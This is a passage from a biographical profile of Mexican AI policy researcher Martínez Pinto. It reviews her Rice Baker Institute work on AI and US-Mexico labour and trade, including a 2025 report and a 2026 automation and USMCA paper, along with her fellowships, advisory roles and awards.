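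She has held the post since at least February 2025, when Rice University's *Baker Institute symposium explores AI and future of work* named her among the scholars leading the center's new work on AI policy. The lead researcher is Rodrigo Ferreira, who teaches computer science at Rice. This affiliation has the clearest published output of those outside the lab, with a report in 2025 and the working paper in 2026.

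The lab has other ties to the group. Rice University's news item *U.S.-Latin America ‘policy lab’ could leverage AI as arena for international collaboration* lists Tróchez Ardila, whom it calls the lab's general manager, as a participant in a hearing on AI in Latin America alongside Ferreira and two of his colleagues. Ferreira also co-wrote the ethics recommendations in Mexico's 2020 national AI agenda, so he and Martínez Pinto may have known each other from the IA2030Mx coalition.

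### The 2025 report on AI and work

The center opened its AI programme with a symposium called "The Future(s) of Work", held on February 6, 2025, according to one speaker's website, *Recent Activities* (2025). The speakers came from universities including MIT and Brown, from the IDB and CAF, and from research organisations in Mexico and elsewhere. They discussed economic integration, automation in manufacturing and services, and how the United States and Mexico could cooperate on research and regulation.

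The report, *AI and US-Mexico Relations: The Future(s) of Work*, followed on May 28. Martínez Pinto is its third author, after Ferreira and Armando Guio Español and before César A. Uribe. Ferreira writes in *New report on AI and The Future(s) of Work* that the report draws on the views of the experts at the symposium. It also covers shifts in US policy on AI regulation and how generative AI has already changed the Latin American workforce.

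The Baker Institute's summary mentions "three clear policy recommendations" without naming them. They are probably close to three proposals that Rice University reports from the symposium:

- new research on how AI affects labour markets in Latin America
- more educational exchanges across the border
- regulation that encourages the ethical use of AI

Participants also suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies or agencies try out a system under a regulator's supervision before general rules apply.

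The main reason for these proposals was that AI will affect workers differently in different countries. Ferreira said this was why the title refers to "futures", and why governments in the region should make policy together. Participants also thought workforce changes would require the United States and Mexico to align their policies, which depends on trust.

The case for more research seems the strongest. More than half of Mexico's workers have informal jobs, so studies of American workers may be a poor guide to what will happen there. Aligning regulation is harder, since US policy was changing when the report came out.

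### Her views on automation and trade in 2026

The working paper is the latest statement of Martínez Pinto's policy views, although she co-wrote it with Sánchez García and Aparicio González, who work for the lab, and Tony Payan, who directs the center. They wrote it between January and May 2026, before the first review of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. The agreement took effect in July 2020 and requires a joint review every six years.

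The paper starts from the observation that Mexican manufacturing exports have grown strongly since 2010, but recent data suggest that factory employment is no longer growing with them. Sánchez García and colleagues think automation could be part of the explanation, though they caution that the pattern is a reason for "analysis rather than inference".

AI probably explains little of it so far. Among manufacturers that use some digital technology, only 1.9% use AI, though 18% of large ones do. Mexico also installed just 5,594 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,164 in the United States. These are raw totals rather than robots per worker, so they exaggerate the gap, but Mexico still doesn't appear to be automating unusually fast. According to the paper, automation is concentrated in a few large exporters, while most smaller firms lack the money, skills and data to do the same.

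Sánchez García and colleagues describe three possible futures. In "Strategic Realignment", automation spreads to smaller suppliers, workers retrain for technical jobs and the three governments renew the agreement. In "Path Continuation", large exporters modernise faster than everyone else, and the agreement survives with more disputes and tougher enforcement. In "Structural Divergence", the gap between the exporters and other firms grows much wider, factory jobs decline and the governments fail to agree on renewal, which leads to annual reviews. They rate the first as unlikely and the second as moderately likely but fragile. They consider divergence the default if Mexico does nothing.

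They support these ratings with cross-impact analysis, a method of judging how strongly each factor in a system affects the others. Their four factors are automation, the labour market, US perceptions of Mexico and the trade review. Each factor can affect the other three, and they rate ten of these 12 possible effects "high" and two "moderate". They conclude that US perceptions and the review drive the system, while automation and the labour market mostly pass on the effects of those two.

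That conclusion depends on very small differences in the ratings. US perceptions and the review each have three "high" effects on the other factors, while automation and the labour market each have two "high" and one "moderate". If the two moderate ratings became high, all four factors would look equally influential. The ratings are also largely expert judgement, as the paper acknowledges. Strong effects between two factors don't show which way either will move, so the prediction of divergence comes mainly from the team's reading of current trends. It may well be right, but without a numerical probability or deadline, it will be hard to score later.

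The policy proposals don't depend much on the matrix. Sánchez García and colleagues want Mexico to treat retraining as economic infrastructure rather than as compensation for people who have already lost their jobs. Each sector would have skills partnerships for work such as maintaining robots and integrating AI into factories. Large exporters would help their suppliers modernise, and public financing would depend on measurable improvements in technology and quality.

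For the trade review, they prefer clearer procedures to new thresholds. For example, they would keep the USMCA's 75% regional content requirement for cars and reduce the cost of proving compliance. They also want more predictable timelines under the Rapid Response Mechanism, which handles labour rights complaints at individual factories. The agreement's chapters on digital trade and competitiveness could support a three-country programme on industrial AI, including common arrangements for data.

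Finally, they want regularly published figures on exports, employment, automation and supplier upgrading. This is probably the most useful proposal, because better figures could show whether automation is really breaking the link between exports and jobs. They give no cost estimates for their proposals, and a closing note describes more specific recommendations as the next step. They also acknowledge that the best outcome would need a fundamental change in Mexico's political environment.

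Unlike most of the lab's earlier work, the manufacturing paper is mainly about competitiveness, investment and how widely the gains from automation spread. It does not discuss women workers separately, whereas the dropout and crowd-work projects were about bias and inequality, especially as they affected women. The difference probably reflects the center's interest in trade more than a change in Martínez Pinto's views, since she was still speaking publicly about gender bias in AI in 2025.

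The institute released the paper without editorial review. The paper's reference list attributes the 2025 report to "García" and Payan, leaving out all four people who wrote it, including Martínez Pinto. It also gives the title of the paper's source on cross-impact analysis as "AI and international trade", which looks like another mistake. For these reasons, it is safer to check the paper's figures against the original statistics.

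### Fellowships

Martínez Pinto's biographies list five fellowships. The first was the Day One Project's Technology Policy Accelerator, a nine-week programme for developing proposals that Congress or the Biden administration could carry out. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *day one project* (2022), participants turned an idea into detailed recommendations, with help from policy advisers and meetings with experienced policymakers.

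The Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Policy Accelerator* (2022) lists her in a cohort of 30. The page dates from January 2022, but the Stimson Center and ITU biographies give 2021, so the programme may have run across the new year or selected its members in 2021. Its focus on US federal policy was a slightly odd fit for someone working on Latin America, but its subjects included the future of work, and technology and trade, both of which she later took up at the Baker Institute.

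Saiph Savage, the computer scientist from the crowd-work project, was in the same cohort. The Federation of American Scientists' profile of Luz Elena González, Martínez Pinto's colleague, describes her as a visiting junior researcher in Savage's research group. González has a profile but isn't on the cohort list, which may mean the three worked on a proposal together. The cohort page doesn't specify which subject Martínez Pinto chose or whether she completed a proposal.

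In 2023 she was a fellow of the Young Leaders of the Americas Initiative, a US government programme run by IREX that included a placement with a host organisation. According to her IREX profile, she wanted to learn what defined public interest technology and how the field was helping to close the digital divide in the United States and contributing to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The profile describes her hopes before the placement, not what she learned from it, and doesn't name the host.

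The other three fellowships are harder to date. The World Bank biography lists her as a Responsible AI Fellow of Microsoft and the Stimson Center, and a fellow of Virginia Tech's Institute for Leadership in Technology. The Baker Institute adds that she was in Virginia Tech's first group of fellows. It also lists a GovTech LATAM fellowship from the IDB; "govtech" means the use of new technology in government and public services. The IDB fellowship may be the most recent of the five, since the World Bank biography leaves it out.

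These biographies don't connect the last three fellowships to any publication or project, so the fellowships are better evidence of her contacts and reputation than of policy work. The Microsoft connection is also relevant because she advises governments on AI, and Microsoft both sells AI systems and commissioned the Borderplex report that one biography credits her with co-writing. There is no evidence that this connection affected her views.

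### Advisory posts, expert networks and awards

The Beeck Center lists Martínez Pinto on its advisory board. She had worked on one of the center's joint projects as a Georgetown student. The Stimson Center and ITU describe her as the board's youngest member, but both biographies seem to date from around 2023, so this may no longer be true. The topics she has advised the center on aren't public.

She also belongs to two UNESCO networks, Women4Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts without Borders, though membership alone isn't evidence that she has carried out an assignment for either. Her documented work with UNESCO is separate and more substantial, and includes the paper on Indigenous peoples and the lab's part in the Guanajuato roadmap. Because UNESCO has also been a partner of her organisation, its recognition of her isn't entirely independent. She is also a former member of the World Economic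 Forum's Global Shapers community.

Most of her awards recognise leadership and visibility. Women in AI North America named her its diversity, equity and inclusion leader of the year in 2023. In 2025 she appeared on a global list of 100 women in AI ethics, and the Mexican publisher Expansión featured her as one of 30 "business promises". The Baker Institute calls her the winner of the 2023 EQUALS in Tech Award, but Itad's *USAID’s Equitable Challenge project wins EQUALS in Tech Award* (2023) reports that the Guanajuato project won it, in the research category, from more than 132 nominees. Itad's account is more specific and names all four partners, so Martínez Pinto most likely shared the award as head of one of the winning organisations.
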